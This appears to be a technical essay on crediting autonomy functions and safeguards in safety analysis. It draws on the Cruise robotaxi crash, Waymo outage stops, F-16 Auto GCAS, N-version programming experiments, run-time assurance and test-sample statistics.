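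Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it was, then selected a response. If it had identified a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. But just before the impact, the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car. It rated the collision as less severe and selected a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software classified its position as unacceptable because of a map error about the lane's edge.

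Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that safety work has to cover functional insufficiencies as well as faults. A functional insufficiency is a limitation that makes a system unsafe in some situation even though nothing has broken. Koopman points out that the sensor data did contain signs of the pedestrian, whose lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

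Braking and pulling over needed different information. To brake, the software only had to detect an object in the road ahead. It did not have to identify the object as a person, because it treated unidentified objects like pedestrians when it selected its response to a collision. To pull over safely, it had to locate her, and its failure to do so, which was tolerable while the car stood still, became disastrous once the car moved.

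A much cruder check, unrelated to detecting people, ended the dragging. The car's self-monitoring detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and put the car into a degraded state, which brought it to a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise had ranked its degraded states by how much driving ability remained. With a moderate malfunction, the car could pull over to the side of the road. After a total loss of its main driving system, it would stop in its lane. This ranking bases the response on the condition of the equipment, which was in good order before the collision. Nobody could have told from it that the software's model of the surroundings was about to go wrong. Koopman would also require that, before the car moves, there be no doubt about the position of anyone nearby, including underneath it.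 He thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision. In this case they connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

In the formula's terms, the pull-over was a needless activation that caused harm. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that this cause could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, that is once every 1 million to 10 million hours, far less often than in the invented example. Pulling over after a collision could still prevent more injuries than it causes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard, but one accident is not enough to show whether it does.

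Cruise made this estimate only after the incident, by reviewing driving records and running simulations for about three weeks. An analyst would have needed the estimate before the incident to credit the pull-over. The company's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

### When stopping causes the trouble

Koopman suggests that public criticism may have contributed to a design in which the vehicle moved so soon. Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and the company was under pressure to keep the streets clear.

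Waymo, a competitor, had cars stop in traffic in the same city on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the local utility's customers, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation check before proceeding, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the resulting delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars halted with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

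Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car. Waymo had introduced it early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. But the formula uses a fixed chance of harm per needless activation, and on 20 December one power cut made many cars wait at the same time. Each additional stationary car made it harder for other vehicles, including emergency vehicles, to get through. The value of c for a single stop on a quiet street is therefore a poor estimate for a day when a whole fleet stops. An analyst has to treat such a day as a separate scenario with a common cause.

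Waymo responded partly by adding capability. It began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce needless stops, but it also removes some checks that might have caught a mistake. The change improves safety only if the extra crossings cause less harm than the stops did. Waymo also paused its service during the outage and directed its cars to pull over and park, which requires more capability than simply stopping.

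A similar problem occurred on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing, though the station had no reports of injuries. Two weeks later, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie wanted new statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies. The case is weaker evidence about stops than the power cut, because these cars were stuck in traffic and had not necessarily stopped as a precaution. It does show that a stationary car is not always in a safe state for the people around it.

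### Where no stop exists

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the only alternative to a function that steers it away from the ground is to do nothing. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet within seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb, and the pilot survived.

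Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, levels the wings, climbs at 5 g and then returns control. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory and one of the system's developers, attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths to collisions with the ground.

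Even a mediocre function can deserve credit in such a setting. Under the worst assumptions in the invented example, the function has a PFD of 0.1 and makes a needless manoeuvre every 100 hours, each with a one per cent chance of harm. The accident rate is then 0.000209 an hour, about twice the rate with the stop. But if no stop is available, the rate without the function is 0.001 an hour, so the function reduces the risk almost fivefold.

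The designers of Auto GCAS nevertheless ranked preventing collisions last among three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere, so that pilots can still fly low, fight and keep close formation. Third, it must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

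*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to systems that monitor a main controller and intervene when necessary, lists detailed rules that follow from this order. For example, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a manoeuvre and switch the system off.

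Each of these rules sacrifices some effectiveness to make needless activations rarer or less harmful. A system that is inactive during landing cannot prevent a crash then. The same trade-off applies to timing. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. Engineers call an unnecessary or untimely intervention a nuisance, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that several studies have looked for ways to avoid them. Frequent nuisances could lead pilots to switch the system off, which would make it entirely ineffective.

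Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure in development tests that ended in 2010. The Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and Shapiro counts four confirmed saves of both pilot and aircraft. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works when the system triggers it. The saves show that the system has prevented real crashes, and few safeguards have such direct evidence.

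Neither figure measures the system's effectiveness, which also depends on how many crashes it failed to prevent. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme for the Air Force in 2003, had faced a similar gap. He could not use an earlier accident study because it had no denominators, so he had to collect flying hours to supply them. The services have still seen enough to extend the system. AFRL dates its introduction on the F-35 to 2019, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades on the F-16, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to two types of jet.

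Auto GCAS takes dramatic action but makes few decisions. It uses no machine learning, has one basic recovery manoeuvre, and avoids ground that is fixed and mapped. Cruise's software had to work out what the car had struck and where that person now was, then choose between responses. An autonomous ship may have to predict the movements of several other vessels. Both Auto GCAS and the ship's autonomy function can do more than stop, but the ship's function can make many more wrong choices, so the good record of Auto GCAS on the F-16 is weak support for crediting it.

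### What capability alone can support

Capability limits how much credit a function can receive. Even if the function always operates and never acts needlessly, its risk reduction factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − e). In the invented example, this limit is 10 for the stop and 100 for the evasive manoeuvre. If the ship needs a factor of 50, the stop cannot provide it, however much the designers improve the relay that cuts the thrusters. They then have a good reason to develop the manoeuvre, or to change the operation so that stopping works more often, for example by lowering the speed.

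The credit depends on more than that limit. The analyst also needs values for q, F and c that apply to this function in the waters where the ship will sail, and tests or service records to support the value of e. Knowing that the ship can steer as well as stop does not provide any of these. In the example, either a tenfold change in the PFD or one needless manoeuvre every 100 hours was enough to reverse the ranking. A design team can easily be wrong by that much before it has built the function.

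The analyst also cannot justify giving the evasive function the same credit as the stop by assuming that it is at least as good. The Cruise robotaxi had already stopped when its software set it moving again.

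## When an autonomy function and a stop may both be counted

A ship that can steer clear can still keep its stop. If the evasive manoeuvre fails, the stop cuts the thrusters, and the analyst would like to take credit for both. LOPA handles such a pair by multiplying one PFD by the other, which is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently. The rule that always holds is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

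Here a safeguard fails if it does not prevent the harm, either because it did not operate or because its action was not enough. Suppose the manoeuvre fails in 2 per cent of demands and the stop in 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.2 per cent of demands, a risk reduction factor of 500. If the stop instead fails in half of the cases in which the manoeuvre has failed, both fail in 1 per cent of demands, and the factor is 100. The manoeuvre alone gives a factor of 50, so in this second case the stop only doubles the risk reduction, whereas with independent failures it would increase it tenfold.

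Tests of the stop by itself cannot reveal the difference, because they sample all demands and the analyst needs to know how the stop performs in the 1 in 50 demands that defeat the manoeuvre. A trial would need about 1,000 demands to produce 20 such cases.

### Shared causes

The most obvious shared causes are failures in parts that both safeguards use. If a ship's radar misses the other vessel, the software neither steers nor triggers the stop. A power failure disables the steering, and the thrusters can then be cut but not reversed to slow the ship. A car that swerves around an obstacle usually has to slow down as well, so worn brakes weaken both the swerve and the stop. The two safeguards may also rely on the same map, in which case a map error like the one that misled Cruise's robotaxi affects both.

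Other causes lie in the design. If the images used to train a ship's camera software include few kayaks, every function that relies on the software may miss kayaks. If the specification assumes that other vessels hold their course, both the manoeuvre and the stop can fail when a vessel turns late. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every copy.

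Separate sensors, power supplies and development teams remove many shared causes of failure, but some situations are hard for any design. Suppose that one encounter in five happens in fog and that neither safeguard ever fails in clear weather. In fog, the manoeuvre fails in one encounter in ten and the stop in one in two, independently of each other. Across all encounters, the manoeuvre fails in 2 per cent and the stop in 10 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.2 per cent, but the actual rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 per cent, five times as high, even if the safeguards share no components.

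Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general form, which comes from an earlier model by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = PFD of A × PFD of B + covariance of their difficulty functions

A difficulty function gives the chance that a channel, here a safeguard, fails on each kind of demand. The covariance is positive if the two channels tend to fail on the same kinds of demand. In the fog example it is 0.8 percentage points, four times the product. Analysts seldom know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

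### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Some software engineers expected programs developed separately to fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

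Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from the result of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

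Individually, the programs were very dependable. Six never failed, and only four failed in more than one case in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The number of shared failures varies widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all the same cases. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The Irvine program failed in fewer than one case in 1,000 overall, but as a backup it would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures. Another Virginia program failed 71 times. The worst program in the experiment failed 9,656 times, but never on any of those 71 cases, so as a backup it would have caught them all. A safeguard's own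 failure rate can therefore be a very poor guide to how well it would work as a backup.

The students had made the same mistakes independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, but the computer's limited precision made this false in borderline cases. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing catches individual slips but leaves common misconceptions in place.

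The experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The two had concluded that calculations assuming independence can overstate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are worthless. Littlewood and Rushby similarly hold that diversity helps on average, but that there is very little evidence of how much it helps in a given system.

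The question of whether failures are independent has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many programs written to one specification. A ship's evasive manoeuvre and its stop differ much more than 27 programs written for the same exercise, which is a reason to expect their failures to be less dependent. But it doesn't justify assuming independence, because fog affects both.

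### A channel simple enough to have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of pair. Their work came from the assessment of Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had to achieve a PFD of 0.001. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it has no design faults.

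They therefore ask a different question about the simple channel. Instead of estimating how often it fails, the assessor estimates the probability that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. A channel without such a fault is "perfect" in their sense. If p_A is the PFD of the complex channel and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is not perfect, then:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

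Both channels can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. The calculation conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault does not change from one demand to the next. If A fails in fog, the assessor learns that the demand was probably difficult, but learns nothing about whether B has a fault. The assessor can therefore multiply A's PFD by the probability that B is imperfect, although they could not multiply the two channels' PFDs.

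In practice, p_A and p_B are judgements, and these can be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that figure directly, with the 99 per cent confidence that ONR uses, would take about 230,000 tests without a failure. Showing a PFD of 10⁻³ for the complex channel takes about 4,600, and the rest of the evidence comes from analysis of the simple channel. A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every demand, including those that nobody thought to test, and is most feasible when the program is small. A simple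 channel can therefore earn credit that testing alone could not justify. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

The value of 10⁻² for P_B means that the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the simple channel has no relevant fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider values down to 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A single failure during the final assessment shows that the channel is not perfect, and the developers then have to replace it. The calculation also leaves out hardware failures, so an analyst has to add the chance that a relay sticks.

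For the ship, the main obstacle is the stop's effectiveness. The stop fails in 10 per cent of encounters because the ship glides on, so it is not perfect, however simple its circuit. Its p_B is therefore 1, and the bound is 2 per cent, the same as for the manoeuvre alone. The designers can change this by restricting the operation, for example to a speed at which the ship always comes to rest before it reaches the object that triggered the stop. If an assessor is then 99 per cent sure that the stop is perfect, and puts C at 0.1 per cent for the radar that both functions share, the bound is 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.12 per cent, most of which comes from the radar.

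### Wrong specifications and misleading sensors

Perfect logic can follow a wrong specification or act on bad data. Littlewood and Rushby discuss two aircraft incidents of this kind. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 on its way to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and a single misconception about what counts as healthy disabled both the control and the warning. The "healthiest" computer was in charge, and it produced correct commands for the pumps but had a fault that kept it from sending them. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded it unless both fuel computers had failed.

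Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the properties a monitor checks from the assurance case for the whole aircraft, because the detailed software requirements may contain the mistake. On the A340, a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier. Any remaining doubt is included in C, or in a similar term for shared sensors.

This makes the doubt explicit but does not reduce it. British assessors commonly refuse to accept a claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby borrow that practice to set C. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but C would still keep the total from falling below 10⁻⁵. The total would then depend almost entirely on C, the only term not supported by a proof or a test.

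The other incident, on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997, is harder to answer. The pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while.

Littlewood and Rushby concede that how well a specified condition matches the real event varies from one demand to another, so an assessor has to measure how reliable the match is and cannot claim it is perfect. For example, a ship's logic might provably cut the thrusters whenever the radar reports an object within 200 metres, but trials are needed to find out whether the radar reports every object within that distance.

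They also count needless activations separately, much as the accident-rate formula does with its F × c term. If either channel can trigger the safe action, each added channel is another source of false triggers. A monitor whose needless action would be harmful must therefore be very unlikely to act needlessly. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for Flight 903.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

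In many autonomous systems, the complex function is normally in control, and a simple backup takes over only when necessary. Computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that control software could be upgraded safely while running. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, which Foo summarises in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* as saying that a simple and reliable core that ensures the critical functions matters more than the degree of diversity. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller that stands by, and a monitor that selects which of them is in control.

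ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies the idea to aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones, under the name run-time assurance. ASTM is a standards organisation. The complex function can be anything that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, including machine learning. Four assured components surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data.
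- The safety monitor watches for misbehaviour.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes control to whichever function the monitor selects.

The monitor triggers the recovery function at a threshold inside the limits that the aircraft must not exceed, so that the function has time to work. In ASTM's example of ground collision avoidance, the complex function is the human pilot and the recovery function is the automatic pull-up.

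Credit goes to the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the data they use. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these components must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Developers can then update the complex function after certification with little new certification work, which would be hard to defend if the safety claim depended on that function. The complex function can sometimes receive credit too. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work that gives partial credit for assurance already done on it, and Littlewood and Rushby mention an aviation guideline under which a system at the highest assurance level can combine an operating channel at a middle level with a monitor at the highest level. Car makers have their own rules for splitting a requirement between two elements, and the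 maritime method has its own rules for counting detections and supervisors.

On the ship, the evasive manoeuvre could be the complex function and the thruster shutdown the recovery function. The analyst would credit the monitored shutdown first. The analyst could give the manoeuvre additional credit only with evidence of how rarely the shutdown is still needed despite the manoeuvre, and of how the shutdown performs in those particular cases.

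ASTM also requires the designer to establish where the protection works:

coverage = situations in which some recovery function works ∩ situations in which some monitor detects the trouble

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. The designer may use the system only inside this coverage, so a claim for it has to address effectiveness as well as integrity. A ship whose only recovery function is a thruster shutdown would have to stay away from rocks, unless the designers added another recovery function, such as holding position. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the same point about mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. The region certified for the backup limits how freely the complex controller can act, and they enlarge that region by switching between several certified backups.

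### When the backup has to perceive and steer

Deciding when to cut the thrusters requires knowledge of the surroundings, even though cutting them does not. ASTM allows the recovery function to use only data that the input manager has assured. Raw output from a neural network does not qualify, so a backup that must sense its surroundings needs a simpler way to do so.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a backup obstacle detector for cars. It applies plain geometry to lidar measurements without identifying what it detects. It needs only the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Because the method is simple, they could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the backup to detect it at a given distance. That distance and the car's braking ability determine the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the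 main software misses an obstacle, the backup brakes the car to a full stop.

The proof holds only if the lidar detects what is ahead, and it may miss a thin sheet seen edge-on or a surface that is very reflective, absorbent or transparent. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, so 75 metres in clear air becomes 75 centimetres in dense fog, and the guaranteed speed drops to almost nothing. This restriction is severe, but the designers know about it in advance, whereas nobody can derive such a limit for a neural network.

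A backup that brakes for every obstacle in view makes needless stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by letting the backup use the lane markings that the main software's neural network detects. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee as long as lane detection does not feed into the obstacle detection that the backup protects. The guarantee would break if the backup used an earlier processing step that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then mislead both the main software and the backup. If lane detection and the main obstacle detection fail together, neither the original design nor this one guarantees safety, and this one carries the higher risk.

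Independence in this proof means only that neither output feeds into the other. Knight and Leveson's programs did not exchange information either, and they still failed together. In the 2026 tests, both kinds of detection came from one neural network using the same cameras and lidar, so the same conditions may well cause both to fail. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

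All these limits apply to a backup that only brakes. A ship's backup that steers would also have to deal with moving traffic, which Auto GCAS does not. It is unlikely to be simple enough to support a claim of perfection, so the analyst must treat both channels as fallible and again needs the probability that the backup fails given that the main system has failed. Until trials show how the backup performs in encounters where the main system has failed, crediting it with a factor of ten is a guess, and even a factor of two assumes that it succeeds in half of them.

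## What evidence supports a higher assumed performance

To credit the ship's evasive manoeuvre with a risk reduction factor of 100, an analyst has to show that it fails to prevent a collision in at most one dangerous encounter in 100. In the other 99, the hardware must work, the software must do what its designers specified, the perception system must detect the other vessel, and the chosen course must avoid the collision. The traffic and weather must also resemble what the analyst assumed, because a figure from a sheltered fjord may be wrong for a busy strait.

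### Evidence for each part of the claim

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works | Component failure rates, deliberate fault injection, regular tests | Design faults |
| The software follows its specification | Reviews, proofs, tests against each requirement | Whether the specification is right |
| Perception detects the hazard | Labelled recordings, trials at sea | Objects and conditions missing from the data |
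| The action prevents the harm | Simulation, staged encounters | Behaviour of other vessels that nobody foresaw |
| Conditions match the assumptions | Traffic and weather records, monitoring in service | Later changes |

Suppose that hardware or software faults stop the manoeuvre in 0.1 per cent of encounters. Perception misses the other vessel in 2 per cent of the rest, and the chosen course is inadequate in 5 per cent of those that remain. The manoeuvre then prevents 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.0 per cent of collisions, reducing their number by a factor of about 14. Cutting hardware and software faults tenfold raises the share prevented to only 93.1 per cent, whereas halving the share of inadequate courses raises it to 95.5 per cent. Component failure rates therefore affect the result least in this example, although they are the easiest of these figures to obtain.

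The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), cites research in which deep neural networks proved fairly insensitive to random memory errors. This is another reason to look beyond the hardware. Engineers can check a particular network by corrupting individual weights, the numbers it learned in training, and counting how often the output becomes unsafe. A network that passes this test may still fail to recognise some objects, such as kayaks, because it never learned to.

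### The number of demands a trial needs

A trial can test the whole chain at once. Let p be the chance that the function fails on a demand. If failure means only that the function did not operate as designed, p is the PFD. If failure means that the ship did not avoid a collision, p also covers effectiveness, and the risk reduction factor is 1/p.

As in ONR's calculation for nuclear software, a function with failure probability p passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a small probability α of being fooled by luck, usually 5 per cent, and requires that a function no better than the claim would pass with at most that probability:

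(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives the number of failure-free demands:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure probability | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These figures are for 95 per cent confidence, and the failure-free column is approximately 3/p. If a test team can stage five encounters a day, 29 encounters take about a week, 299 take 60 days, and 2,995 take 600 days. Almost any project can therefore test the default factor of 10 for an ordinary control system. Testing a factor of 100 is demanding but feasible, and testing a factor of 1,000 would keep a ship on trial for more than two working years.

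The 95 per cent confidence level means that if p were 0.01 or worse, at most one trial in 20 would end with 299 successes. It is not the probability that p is below 0.01, which also depends on how plausible it was before the trial that the function was this good.

### Independence, representativeness and changes

Demands that are too similar add little evidence. Running the same simulated encounter 299 times tests only that encounter. Ten encounters on the same afternoon share the weather, the state of the sensors and probably the crew of the target boat, so 30 such afternoons may provide much less evidence than 300 independent demands.

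The demands also have to occur in the same proportions as in service. Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous encounters happen in fog, where the manoeuvre fails half the time, and that it never fails in clear weather. Its overall failure probability is then 0.025. A trial held only in clear weather will produce 299 successes every time, but if testers draw encounters in the right proportions, the function has only about one chance in 2,000 of passing. Testers can also run separate trials for fog and clear weather and weight the results by how often each occurs, but they then need enough demands in fog to estimate the failure probability there.

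Allowing one failure raises the required number of demands by more than half, as the last column of the table shows. Those counts apply only if the testers decided in advance to allow one failure and did not change the software afterwards. A team that keeps extending a failed trial until the results meet the target gives the function extra chances to pass by luck.

Developers usually want to correct the fault, but the record then describes only the old version of the function, so strictly the count returns to zero. For conventional software, they may be able to keep part of the record by showing that the correction affects only one branch of the program. This is much harder to show for a neural network. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can also alter how the model handles others, and that testers cannot examine each effect separately. If developers retrain the ship's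 camera software to recognise kayaks, they cannot assume that it still recognises rowing boats as well as before.

### What testing cannot reach

For a function that works continuously, the evidence is counted in hours instead of demands. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is at most λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours without such a failure. The limit for PL d and SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, which would take three million hours to show, or 342 years on one ship. The rate aviation requires for its most critical functions, one in a billion hours, would take 342,000 years.

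Butler and Finelli made this case in 1993. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers remove faults, and found that these still require impractical amounts of testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that when a system has run for some time without failure, an assessor with no prior knowledge can give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. Evidence from good engineering practice, earlier products and formal proof supports stronger claims, but in their judgement not a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

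These results do not rule out higher credit for the evasive manoeuvre. Demonstrating a failure probability of 0.01 takes 299 demands, and the arguments that such testing is impossible apply only to probabilities several powers of ten lower. However, trials alone cannot justify SIL 4 credit or, for most projects, SIL 3 credit.

Within these limits, more recent work makes smaller claims that are still useful. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) considers an operator who starts with a small amount of driving and expands only while no accident occurs. The paper calculates how likely the vehicle is to complete the next stage without an accident, rather than whether it is safe enough for its whole life. Each safe stage supports a somewhat longer one. The method needs some initial confidence that the vehicle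 is already very safe, and it fails if the later stages are harder than the earlier ones. For example, a ship's safe record in an empty fjord is little evidence that it will be safe in a harbour.

### Using earlier evidence conservatively

Bayesian methods require the assessor to state a degree of belief before the trial and update it after each demand. The weakness is that, to do the calculation, analysts usually represent the initial belief as a smooth probability distribution over all possible values of p, and the shape of that distribution can add confidence that nobody consciously claimed.

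Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood, Bishop and colleagues developed, removes this hidden contribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst case for everything else. If design reviews leave an assessor 90 per cent sure that the manoeuvre's failure probability is no higher than 0.001, and the project wants to claim 0.01, the worst case puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 0.001 and the remaining 10 per cent just above 0.01, where a bad function is hardest to expose. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so reaching odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, takes 83 successes instead of 299.

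If the reviews leave the assessor only 50 per cent sure, the same calculation requires 326 successes, more than the standard formula requires. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that a conservative assessor of autonomous vehicles may likewise need either fewer or more test miles than under the standard formula, depending on the prior evidence.

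How much trial evidence an assessor needs depends heavily on their initial confidence, and one who starts 99 per cent sure needs none. That confidence should not be based on the assessor's impression of the team. The best basis would be a record of how the same developers' earlier functions, built in the same way, performed after similar reviews. Few developers of evasive functions have built enough of them to have such a record.

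### Simulation

A simulator can run a hundred thousand encounters in the time it takes to stage a few at sea, including ones too dangerous to stage with people aboard. Testers can inject faults at any point in the system, and they know the true position of every vessel. For these reasons, TR 5469 recommends simulation for exploring large numbers of scenarios.

A simulator's results depend on its makers' assumptions. If they left out sea clutter, the false radar echoes from waves, the radar will perform better in simulation than at sea. Running more simulated encounters reduces the statistical error but doesn't correct this one. TR 5469 therefore calls for developers to validate the simulator itself by checking whether it suits the purpose, whether it can reveal the faults in question, whether its programs are correct, and how closely it reproduces real measurements.

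The formula for demands also applies to that last check. If a team repeats 29 simulated encounters with the real ship and the outcome matches every time, it can be 95 per cent confident that the simulator is wrong about fewer than one encounter in ten. This result is useful, but it is too weak to support a claim of 0.01 that rests entirely on simulated encounters. The developers can strengthen the evidence by checking parts of the simulator against physical data. For example, a day at sea yields only a handful of complete encounters but thousands of radar measurements to compare with the sensor model.

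### Staged tests and field records

Staged tests use the real ship, with its real delays and inertia, but they cover only scenarios that someone has thought of and made safe enough to run. The helmsman of the target boat knows what the ship is supposed to do and will turn away if it does not. A modest number of repetitions can be enough for a physical quantity that varies little, such as stopping distance from a given speed, but perception varies far more. TR 5469 accepts repeated on-site runs as the final check of a stopping function, but proposes testing the detection of people on a large database, sized from the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

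Field records include situations that nobody thought to stage in a test, but they accumulate slowly. At one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, a single ship would take 34 years to have 299 such encounters. A fleet of 34 identical ships would take one year, provided that they all run the same software throughout.

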